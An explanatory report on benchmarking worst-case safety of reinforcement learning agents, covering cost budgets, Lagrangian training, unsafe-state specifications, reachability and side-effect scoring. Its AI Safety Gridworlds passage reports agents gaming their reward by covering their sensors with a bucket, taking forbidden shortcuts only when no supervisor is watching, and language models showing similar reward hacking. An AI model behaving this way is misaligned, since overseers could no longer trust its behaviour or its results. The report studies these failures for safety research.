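# Benchmarking the worst-case safety of reinforcement learning agents

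## How reinforcement learning agents are trained and scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total numerical reward. Researchers have used it to beat the best human players at Go, to control walking robots and, more recently, to fine-tune language models. An agent can do well on average but occasionally do something its designers wanted never to happen. For example, a delivery robot may reach its goal in nearly every run but drive into a person in one. Benchmarks of worst-case safety are meant to measure how severe and how frequent such failures are, with tests that different research groups can repeat and compare.

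### A robot in a room

For example, a small wheeled robot might have to cross a room to reach a goal. Circles painted on the floor mark hazard zones. The robot can drive over them, but its designers want it to go around them.

At each time step the robot is in some *state*, which consists of its position, heading and speed, and the locations of the goal and the hazards. It takes an *action*, such as how hard to drive forward and how sharply to turn. The physics of the room, or of a simulated room, then produces the next state, often with some randomness. The environment also returns a *reward*, which might be a small bonus for each bit of progress towards the goal and a larger one on arrival.

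A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It usually assigns a probability to every possible action, and in current work it is a neural network. An *episode* is one complete run, from a starting state to an end or a time limit, and the *return* is the total reward collected in that episode. The starting layout, the physics and the policy's choice of actions can all be random, so the return varies between episodes even when the policy stays the same. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return $J_R(\pi)$, which is the average return over all the episodes that the policy $\pi$ could produce. The agent performs poorly at first, but the training algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the network after each batch so that actions that led to high returns become more likely.

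### The trouble with a single reward

This reward does not yet account for the hazards. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for each step the robot spends in a hazard zone. If the penalty is small, going straight through the hazards still earns more reward than avoiding them, so the robot does that. A large penalty makes nearly every early movement lose reward, and the robot learns to stand still. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes the same two failures for a robot reaching towards a target among obstacles, with reckless movement at low collision penalties and too little exploration at high ones.

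An intermediate penalty weight may work, but it is hard to find and does not carry over from one robot to another. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots to move forward while keeping their average motor torque under a limit of 25%. They tried several fixed penalty weights, then a weight that the algorithm adjusted during training. The table below covers three of their six robots, and each cell gives the final torque followed by the reward.

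| Penalty weight | HalfCheetah (two legs) | Ant (four legs) | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 28.6%, 617.1 |
| 0.00001 | 40.8%, 2462.3 | 35.9%, 1233.5 | 28.1%, 617.1 |
| 0.1 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 28.5%, 1151.8 |
| 100 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 30.5%, 119.4 |
| Adjusted in training | 26.7%, 1547.1 | 15.2%, 1031.5 | 24.3%, 606.1 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the HalfCheetah agent earns no reward. The Ant agent meets the limit and earns about three quarters of the reward it would without the penalty, while the Humanoid agent still exceeds the limit.

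Finding penalty weights that work gets harder as the number of rules grows. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) tried seven penalty weights per rule in an arena with patches of lava, training one agent for every combination. With a single rule, that the agent should look at a marker 90% of the time, every weight produced an agent that complied. With a second rule, to stay out of the lava 99% of the time, only 2 of the 49 agents both complied and performed well. With a third, about not running out of energy, none of the 343 agents did. A finer grid of weights might have produced some, but would have required many more training runs.

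Chatbot developers also have difficulty setting the size of a safety penalty. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes training a therapy chatbot on a score for counselling skill minus a penalty for safety violations. With no penalty, the violation rate rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often pushed the combined reward below zero early in training and made training unstable, so the developers chose 0.1.

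For some problems, no fixed penalty gives the right answer. Suppose the robot's only way to the goal earns a reward of 10 and takes 50 steps through hazard zones, while waiting at the door earns nothing and is harmless. If the designers will tolerate an average of 25 hazard steps per episode, the best policy they allow crosses in half of the episodes. But with a penalty of $w$ per hazard step, crossing is worth $10 - 50w$, so the robot should always cross if $w$ is below 0.2 and never cross if it is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the two options are worth the same, and the reward doesn't favour any particular mixture of them. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a two-state problem of this kind. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another in which no weighted sum of rewards induces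 the desired policy. Designers also can't easily tell in advance whether a problem is of this kind. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that, for neural networks in general, checking would mean solving the constrained problem first.

### A separate cost and a budget

The alternative is to keep the hazards out of the reward altogether. The environment emits a second number, the *cost*, which in the room is 1 for every step inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. Added up over an episode, it gives the episode cost, and the designers choose a *cost budget* $d$. The standard formal model, the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), then asks for the policy that solves

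$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected episode cost. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in the hazard zones, on average.

Splitting the objective in two breaks with the reward hypothesis, the long-standing idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, examines this idea. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) of OpenAI made the most influential case for the split in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that a designer can state a budget before training, but cannot work out the correct penalty from a safety requirement without running the algorithm. Past some point, reducing the cost further also tends to bring no useful gain, and a budget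 marks that point. A rule such as "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building, so designers can reuse its cost function across tasks.

Critics reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues answer that the methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. That is a fair answer about training, but it helps a benchmark less, because an agent that does harm the cost function omits will still get a good score.

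In this literature, "safe" very often refers to an average. Some stricter safety constraints limit the chance of ever entering an unsafe state, but *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists expected total cost among the most popular formulations, and it remains in everyday use. For example, *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) calls a policy safe if its expected cost in the environment where it will operate is within the limit.

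The usual way to train an agent on a CMDP is to make the penalty weight a variable, the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$. The algorithm improves the policy on $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$ and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. It raises $\lambda$ when the average episode cost is above the budget $d$ and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is below $d$. The last row of the torque table comes from a method of this type.

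The multiplier method is a search procedure and gives little guarantee that an agent will stay within its limit. In the torque experiments, the HalfCheetah ended slightly over its limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the standard update oscillates and overshoots, so agents exceed the limit during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still list oscillation and frequent violations as weaknesses of existing methods, including the PID method that Stooke and colleagues proposed as a remedy.

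Even so, training with constraints can produce a higher benchmark score than training on that score directly. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes. The benchmark they used gives a scene an overall score of zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. When they used that score directly as the reward, the model scored 0.612 on the benchmark's first stage, down from 0.651 before reinforcement learning. When they treated collisions, drivable area and driving direction as constraints with adjustable multipliers, it scored 0.774.

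The same researchers ran a small grid world with lava on a fifth of the tiles and a 1% limit on the lava rate. In their recommended version of the method, the lava rate rose towards the limit during training as the multiplier adapted. They count this as success because the agent was using its allowance. A policy trained this way may therefore visit hazards about as often as the limit allows when hazards lie on the way to reward.

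### Safety while learning, and safety afterwards

An agent that learns by trial and error will try harmful things. *Safe exploration* is the problem of limiting the harm done during learning, which Ray and colleagues measure as the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), for example, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning directly in its environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on forbidden grass during training. Agents trained inside a learned simulator spent none there, because they did not act in the real environment during training.

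A finished policy can be unsafe even if it earns a high return or caused no harm during training. The agent with the 50,000 grass steps reached the highest return the task allows and still drove on grass afterwards, because its reward included no penalty for doing so. A policy trained in a simulator may harm nobody during training and then break its limit on the real machine.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected developers to shift towards training in the real world, which would have made safe exploration the pressing problem. That shift has mostly not happened for high-stakes systems. According to Tangri and Calliess, developers still rarely train such policies in the environment where they will use them, partly because simulators are faster. *SPiDR* (2025) reports that simulators compress hours of real experience into minutes on consumer hardware. Failures in simulation hurt no one, so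 what matters is how the policy behaves after it leaves the simulator. The rest of this report therefore deals mainly with the finished policy.

### What a benchmark fixes

Before 2019, research groups working on safe exploration used different environments and evaluation procedures, so their methods were hard to compare. Reinforcement learning had already benefited a good deal from shared test sets such as the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym as a shared test set for safety.

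A benchmark like this fixes choices that would otherwise differ from paper to paper. It sets the task, the definition of cost, and how the layout varies. Safety Gym, for example, rearranges the room at random for each episode so that a robot cannot simply memorise one path. Users also need to agree on a budget, a number of test episodes, and a number of separate training runs, because the same algorithm produces different policies when started from different random numbers. The original Safety Gym experiments used 1,000-step episodes, a budget of 25 and three training runs per environment, and any policy over budget ranked below every policy within it.

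The cost budget of 25 is less well justified than its long use might suggest. The Safety Gym software supplied the cost signal but left the budget to the user, and its creators chose 25 for their own experiments. Seven years later, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use the same budget and episode length in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, and test each finished policy for 100 episodes.

The result is usually a mean return and a mean cost. These are often means of means. Ray and colleagues, for example, average over episodes, then over training runs, then over environments. But harm happens in particular episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget of 25. In the room, a robot with this policy usually avoids the hazards, but in one episode out of ten it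 spends a tenth of its time inside them. If the painted circles represent an open stairwell, the designers need to know about those ten episodes.

Training does not correct for this either. The multiplier's update depends only on the gap between mean cost and budget, so it is the same for this policy as for one with a cost of 10 in every episode. Since 10 is below the budget of 25, the update lowers the penalty on hazards.

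## What counts as an unsafe state

An *unsafe state* is a state that the agent must not enter under a given specification. Researchers have written such specifications as lists of forbidden states, cost functions, rules about the order of events, and collections of safe examples. The same run can pass under one specification and fail under another, so researchers have to choose a specification before they can count dangerous episodes.

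### Lists and costs

The simplest specification is a list. The designer marks out a set $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ of states, such as every position inside the stairwell, and limits the agent's visits to it. Wachi and colleagues distinguish two such limits. One applies to the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode. Leaving out discounting, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \mathbb{1}(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}})\right] \le \xi,$$

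where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, $H$ is the last step and $\xi$ is the limit. The other applies to the chance of entering the set at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h\right] \le \xi.$$

The robot that averages 10 hazard steps because of one bad episode in ten has an entry probability of 0.1. The entry probability cannot exceed the expected count, so an algorithm that keeps the expected count at or below 0.01 also keeps the probability at or below 1%. This bound is only useful when the limit on the count is small, because an agent can enter a hazard zone in every episode and still stay within a limit of 25 unsafe steps.

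A list of unsafe states doesn't show how severe each one is. Brushing against a chair and knocking over a child would both be listed as collisions. A cost function $c(s,a)$ that takes only the values 0 and 1 is equivalent to a list, but a cost function can also give worse events higher values. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), for example, uses side-effect scores that a hospital drew up. Fatigue of grades 0 to 4 scores 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 respectively, while hair loss scores 1 at every grade above 0. The overall index for a treatment cycle is the sum of the patient's side-effect scores.

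The hospital's table scores the most severe hair loss the same as mild fatigue. It also scores grade 4 fatigue the same as grade 3, so an agent that pushed patients from grade 3 to grade 4 would not be scored as less safe. Adding up scores over time causes a further problem, which *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) illustrates with traffic. A car has to keep its distance from other vehicles at every moment because a collision takes only one time step, but an expected total spreads the danger of that moment over the whole drive.

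### Rules about order

Some requirements depend on what has already happened. A hospital robot may enter a ward after disinfecting its wheels but not before, so the same position is sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for rules of this kind. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

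$$\varphi = \neg S_U \;\mathsf{U}\; S_T,$$

which means "not unsafe until target": the agent must reach a state in the target set $S_T$ without first entering a state in the unsafe set $S_U$. The designer then requires $\varphi$ to hold with at least a chosen probability.

This rule places no restriction on the agent after it has reached the target. It also counts an agent that never reaches the target as a failure, however harmless it is. In one test on a frozen-lake grid, Galesloot and colleagues trained agents on small datasets and got policies that avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. They reasonably describe these policies as safe, but the policies do not satisfy "not unsafe until target". A designer who cares only about the holes can use a plain "avoid" formula instead.

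### Learning the rule from examples

People often act safely without being able to state the rule they follow. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* starts from recordings of safe behaviour and searches for constraints that would explain it. Many different constraints can explain the same recordings, so the usual methods look for a minimal set.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) skip the explicit constraints. They train a second network to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ comes from the demonstrations. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, learns from a step reward of

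$$R_t = I(s_t)\, r_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t) + (1 - I(s_t)) \log \phi(s_t),$$

where $I(s_t)$ is an assessment, between 0 and 1, of whether the state is safe. In familiar states the agent mostly receives the task reward. In unfamiliar ones it mostly receives the logarithm, which is a penalty that grows as the state looks less like anything a demonstrator visited. The algorithm also pushes down the estimated value of unfamiliar steps when it rises above that of a matched demonstrated step, so that a high expected reward does not easily outweigh the doubt.

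The SafeQIL experiments used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. People steering by keyboard recorded 40 runs per task, all with zero cost. The table gives mean reward, then mean cost, for these human runs, SafeQIL, VICRL (an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over constraints), and an ordinary agent trained on reward alone.

| Task | People | SafeQIL | VICRL | Reward alone |
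|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4, 0 | 5.3, 34.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 27.5, 49.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3, 0 | 27.1, 29.3 | 26.3, 5.5 | 58.8, 392.2 |
| Press buttons | 14.1, 0 | −3.8, 70.1 | −14.1, 34.7 | 19.5, 299.3 |
| Push a box | 7.5, 0 | −0.6, 57.2 | −9.1, 55.8 | 1.5, 245.4 |

SafeQIL lowered the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the agent trained on reward alone. Although it was given only zero-cost runs, its mean cost was still above 25 on all four tasks. On the button and box tasks, its reward was also negative, while people got a positive reward at zero cost.

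Part of the difficulty seems to be the definition of an unsafe state. A state may be missing from the recordings because it is deadly, or because no one's route went through it. An agent that learns from forty recorded runs can't distinguish the two cases, so it will avoid some harmless states and misjudge some dangerous ones.

### Doomed states

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m away. Its maximum braking is 5 m/s², and it has no room to steer around the wall. The distance it needs to stop is

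$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ m}.$$

A car is driving toward a wall and, even under full braking, will hit it in two seconds at 10 m/s. A cost function for collisions is still zero because the car has not touched anything yet. The car is in a *doomed state*, a state that is not itself unsafe but from which every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe one.

The driver's mistake came earlier, when the car passed the 40 m mark at 20 m/s without braking. If the car holds that speed and the cost is recorded only at the wall, the cost arrives two seconds later, which makes it harder for a learning algorithm to connect the crash with the action that caused it. Doomed states can also distort a benchmark score, because the benchmark records a cost of zero if the episode reaches its time limit while the car is still 30 m from the wall.

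A designer could add the doomed states to the forbidden list but would have to find them first. The standard way is to work backwards. Let $h(s)$ be the violation in state $s$. For the car this is the impact speed if it is touching the wall, and zero everywhere else. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$. Then the value

$$V(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\; \min_a V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

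is the larger of the state's own violation and the best achievable next value. It gives the worst violation that even perfect driving from $s$ cannot prevent. Starting at the wall and working back gives $V = \sqrt{v^2 - 2bd}$ at distance $d$, or zero when $2bd$ is larger than $v^2$. At 20 m/s the value is 17.3 m/s when the car is 10 m away, 10 m/s at 30 m, and zero from 40 m outwards. States with $h(s) = 0$ and $V(s) > 0$ are the doomed ones.

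*Reachability analysis* determines which states allow a system to avoid failure. The version for continuous time and motion is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The calculation is easy for the car, which has only a position and a speed, but the amount of computation grows very quickly with each added variable. Lin and colleagues add that researchers who brought this analysis into reinforcement learning at first concentrated on safety and left out how well the agent does its task.

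With a *control barrier function*, the designer doesn't have to compute the whole map. The designer proposes a function $B(s)$ that is zero or positive on a set of safe states, and shows that in each of them some action keeps it from falling below zero. For the car, $B = d - v^2/2b$ works. This is the distance left after an emergency stop. It is 10 m if the car is 50 m from the wall, and −10 m if the car is 30 m away. Full braking keeps $B$ constant, so a car that starts with $B$ positive can always keep it positive. Wachi and colleagues relate barrier functions to one of the strictest formulations in their survey, in which the cost must stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1.

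Both approaches depend on knowing the physics. On a wet road with braking of only 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop. A car 45 m from the wall can't stop in time, but a calculation that assumes a dry road would count its state as safe. Conversely, assuming weak braking on a dry road would forbid states that are harmless. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent that doesn't know the physics at all can't work out from a list of safe states which actions will keep the next state safe. They therefore train a separate emergency controller to make staying inside the safe set as likely as possible over long runs, even if the task controller chooses the worst actions available to it.

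When chance affects what happens next, doom becomes a matter of degree. Galesloot and colleagues run the recursion on probabilities. Target states have the value 1 and unsafe states the value 0, and for every other state

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. A state with a value of 0.6 leaves the best policy a 40% chance of failing. In their randomly generated test problems, many actions carried some risk of eventually leading to a trap, so that a completely safe policy was hard to find and may not have existed.

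In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel required the agent to remain able to return to its safe starting state, which is stricter than requiring it not to be doomed. A robot at the bottom of a ramp it cannot climb would break this rule even if it were in no danger. They dropped the assumption that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues note that most learning algorithms make this assumption, which is false after a catastrophe.

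### Harms that nobody listed

All of this takes the set of unsafe states as given. *Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, an article by the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases, gives a classic example of why that set is hard to specify. A cleaning robot may smash a vase because it stands on the shortest path. The designers can add the vase to the list of things the robot must not break, and perhaps every other object in the room, but the list would still omit a cat or a guest who comes in later. They might forbid the robot to change anything, but that could also prevent it from cleaning.

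*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced an early set of tests for this problem, built at DeepMind. The set has nine worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right for at most 100 steps. In most of them, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Each world also has a *performance function*, a second score that the agent never observes and that includes what the designers care about but left out of the reward.

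In one of these worlds, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it can never be moved, or take a longer route that pushes it sideways. The performance function subtracts 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the direct route scores 45 on reward and 35 on performance, while the longer route scores 43 on both. An agent that maximises reward therefore pushes the box into the corner to save two steps. In another world, the performance function always subtracts 30 for taking a shortcut, but the agent's reward includes this penalty only when a supervisor is present.

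Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to collect high reward, but they also took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent and ignored whether the box could be moved back. In a tomato-watering world, both algorithms put a bucket over the agent's head so that every plant looked watered. In another test, the researchers moved a bridge over lava by one cell after training, and average returns were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. They removed the worst quarter of the training runs before averaging because A2C was unstable. Removing those runs makes the curves easier to read but leaves out the ones that matter most for a safety test.

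Leike and colleagues accept that the hidden score can seem unfair, since it penalises an agent for breaking a rule it was never given. They answer that designers of real systems also leave things out of the reward, and would want the agent to follow their intention. They were looking for general methods, such as a preference for reversible actions or a way of asking people for feedback. A method tuned to these particular hidden scores would not count as progress. This is a good defence of the worlds as illustrations, but they are weaker as a benchmark because each performance function fits one small grid and may not carry over to another instance of the same problem.

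*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of all nine worlds, without stating the goal. In the supervisor world, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. Further reinforcement learning widened such gaps in smaller models. An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. One world has a tile that sometimes switches the agent off, and the hidden score is high if the agent doesn't disable the switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored near the maximum because it misidentified the tile as an object to collect and walked into it.

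Gallego tried a compromise between hiding the rule and writing it down. A language model attempted the task, received one bit per step indicating whether the step was dangerous, and then wrote safety rules for its next attempts. After three rounds of three episodes, the median performance in the box world was 43 for both models tested, compared with 35 for models that reflected on reward alone. Gallego argues for this design on the grounds that a reviewer can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to explain the rule behind it. That is plausible, but the warnings in this experiment came from the hidden performance function, so someone had already specified which steps were dangerous.

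### Scoring side effects in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built *SafeLife 1.0* to study side effects that no designer had placed by hand. The environment uses Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red ones. Nearby green patterns don't affect the reward, but they are fragile, so a careless agent sets off changes that spread well beyond the cell it touched.

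To score the damage, the benchmark compares the board after the agent's episode with the board as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Since some boards develop at random, it samples 1,000 successive states in each case and averages them into a density map $\rho$ for each type of cell. The score is the *earth mover's distance* between the two maps,

$$d = \text{EMD}(\rho_{\text{agent}}, \rho_{\text{no action}}),$$

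which is the least total effort of rearranging one map into the other. Moving a cell by $k$ squares costs $\tanh(k/5)$, so a shift of two squares costs 0.38, and creating or destroying a cell costs 1. An agent that leaves the green cells alone scores zero.

The test uses 100 fixed levels per task. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a standard algorithm and, in some runs, subtracted a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows averages as fractions of the possible maximum. Yellow patterns are random and regrow after a disturbance.

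| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, static board | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| Build, static board | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| Build, static board | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | none present |
| Remove, static board | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none present |
| Remove, static board | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | none present |
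| Remove, random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove, random growth | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

On static boards, the penalty makes the agent somewhat safer but reduces its performance. With random growth, the penalty does harm because the agent destroys the yellow patterns to return the board to its starting state. This problem comes from using the starting state as the baseline, but other baselines have faults too. If the baseline is what would happen if the agent stopped acting now, the least disruptive choice for an agent driving a car might be to let go of the wheel.

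Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got better results with a method called *attainable utility preservation*. It gives the agent an auxiliary goal, unrelated to the task, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve it. With one such goal the reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\big|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

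where $Q$ is the value attainable for the auxiliary goal and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Breaking things tends to reduce what an agent can do later, whatever it wants, so even an arbitrary goal may register the damage. On the building task with random growth, the agent earned 111% of the reward of an ordinary agent with 39% of its side effects. On an easy removal task it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and the simple penalty on changed cells did much better. The researchers tested these agents on the levels they had trained on, so the figures don't show how well the caution carries over to new ones.

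*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife's building and removal tasks, and Weights & Biases ran a public benchmark on version 1.2. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation. It replaces the fixed weight $\lambda$ with one adjusted during operation, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

### How large a penalty must be

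Designers who have a list of unsafe states may not need a separate cost. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue that a large enough penalty in the reward is sufficient, and they give a formula for its size. In their setting, entering an unsafe state ends the episode, and a policy is safe if it makes that ending as unlikely as possible from every state. Minimizing failures in this way differs from keeping them within a budget. The robot that should cross the hazards in half of its episodes had no correct fixed penalty because its designers would tolerate 25 hazard steps.

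The reward for entering an unsafe state should lie below

$$\bar R_{\text{MIN}} = \min\left\{R_{\text{MIN}},\; (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

$R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest average time to reach an end state under any policy that is certain to reach one. The *controllability* $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 when actions always work as intended and falls towards 0 as outcomes become random. An agent may accept an unsafe ending to escape a long route with low rewards, so the penalty must exceed the most reward it could gain by doing so. The penalty must be larger still if careful behaviour only slightly improves the chance of a safe ending.

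In the paper's example, a short chain of states, the goal is two steps from the start, the unsafe state is one step away, and the agent loses 1 reward per step. If it loses only 1 for entering the unsafe state, it will go there, because it would lose more by walking to the goal. The formula gives a threshold of −2, and any larger penalty makes the goal the better choice. If actions lead to the wrong state a quarter of the time, $C$ falls to 0.5 and the threshold becomes −4.

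Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any milder penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe. This is true of the chain when actions are reliable, but not in general. If the safe exit is one step away and the unsafe state is five steps away, the agent will take the safe exit without any extra penalty, although the formula gives −5. The formula is better read as giving a sufficient penalty. Making the penalty much larger has a drawback, since larger penalties slowed learning in their experiments.

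In practice, nobody knows $D$ and $C$ for a complicated robot, so the algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the difference between the highest and lowest values seen so far. On Safety Gym tasks, Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that agents trained this way learned to reach the goal while avoiding hazards, whereas established constrained methods often hit them. Their definition of safety is relative, so the best possible policy counts as safe even if it fails in 30% of episodes.

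### Who chooses the labels

A hospital chose the side-effect scores in the chemotherapy example. In a benchmark, the software's developers usually decide what counts as unsafe, and later users tend to inherit that decision with the code. Even the keyboard demonstrations for SafeQIL were "safe" only according to Safety-Gymnasium's cost function.

The same environment can give quite different results depending on how the task treats contact with a hazard. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the usual Safety Gym goal task so that touching a hazard ends the episode. A robot that clips the edge of one hazard for a single step in every episode fails every episode of this version, but in the usual version its mean cost is 1, far below the limit of 25.

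Ending the episode can also make a dangerous agent look safer. Suppose a suite counts unsafe steps, stops the run after a fatal crash, and allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A car whose only unsafe step in each episode is a fatal crash averages 1 and passes, while a robot that spends 30 steps per episode on painted circles fails.

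## What "worst case" can mean

After designers label the unsafe states and choose the costs, they still have to decide how to judge a policy whose cost varies from episode to episode. "Worst case" can mean the worst episodes, the worst moment within an episode, or the worst physical conditions the agent could meet. A policy that is safe in one sense can be unsafe in another.

### One policy, six criteria

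The table applies six criteria to the earlier policy, which has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. In this example, each unsafe step costs 1, an episode has 1,000 steps, and the unsafe steps are equally likely to fall anywhere in a bad episode. $C$ is the episode cost and $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$. The budget is 25, and the limits of 0.025 and 0.01 are illustrative.

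| Criterion | Requirement | Value for this policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | 10 | Pass |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_h] \le 0.025$ for every $h$ | 0.01 | Pass |
| Chance of ever being unsafe | $\mathbb{P}[c_h > 0 \text{ for some } h] \le 0.01$ | 0.1 | Fail |
| CVaR at 0.1 | mean of the worst tenth $\le 25$ | 100 | Fail |
| Total within budget, with probability one | $\mathbb{P}[C \le 25] = 1$ | 0.9 | Fail |
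| No unsafe step, with probability one | $\mathbb{P}[c_h \le 0] = 1$ for every $h$ | 0.99 | Fail |

The survey by Wachi and colleagues covers seven formulations, including all of these except *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Of the survey's other two, one limits the expected number of unsafe steps, and the other lets the limit on each step vary over time, as a speed limit does during a drive.

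The policy passes on expected cost at each step only because its unsafe steps are spread evenly. If they always fell between steps 500 and 599, the expected cost at each of those steps would be 0.1 and the policy would fail, even though its episodes would be no worse.

### Which criteria are stricter

Some of the criteria imply others. If the total stays within 25 with probability one, then CVaR is within 25 at every level, and if CVaR is within 25, so is the mean. For CVaR at a fixed level such as 0.1, neither implication holds in reverse. If CVaR at 0.1 is within the budget, then at most one episode in ten exceeds it.

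Limiting how often episodes exceed the budget doesn't guarantee that the mean stays within it. If 5% of episodes go over budget with a cost of 1,000 each and the rest have no cost, the mean is 50. Similarly, meeting a limit on the total doesn't guarantee meeting a limit on each step. A ceiling of 0.025 on every step keeps a 1,000-step total within 25, but a total of 25 can include a step with a cost of 1.

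Wachi and colleagues work out some of these relations formally. They call one problem a *conservative approximation* of another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative approximation of a limit on the chance of ever being unsafe, and it can be very conservative. Suppose a policy becomes unsafe in one episode in a thousand and then stays unsafe for 100 steps. Its chance of ever being unsafe is 0.001, a tenth of a 1% limit. But its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, so a designer who enforces the 1% limit by capping that number at 0.01 would reject the policy.

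They also show how to turn a limit on the total into limits on single steps, by keeping track of the remaining budget. Without discounting, the remaining budget at step $h$ is

$$\eta_h = d - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} c_k,$$

and the total stays within $d$ exactly when $c_h \le \eta_h$ at every step. A robot that has spent 24 of its 25 hazard steps may take one more. An agent that observes $\eta_h$ along with its position can therefore learn to be more careful as the budget runs out, though this is no help if it is already too deep in the hazard zone to leave in time.

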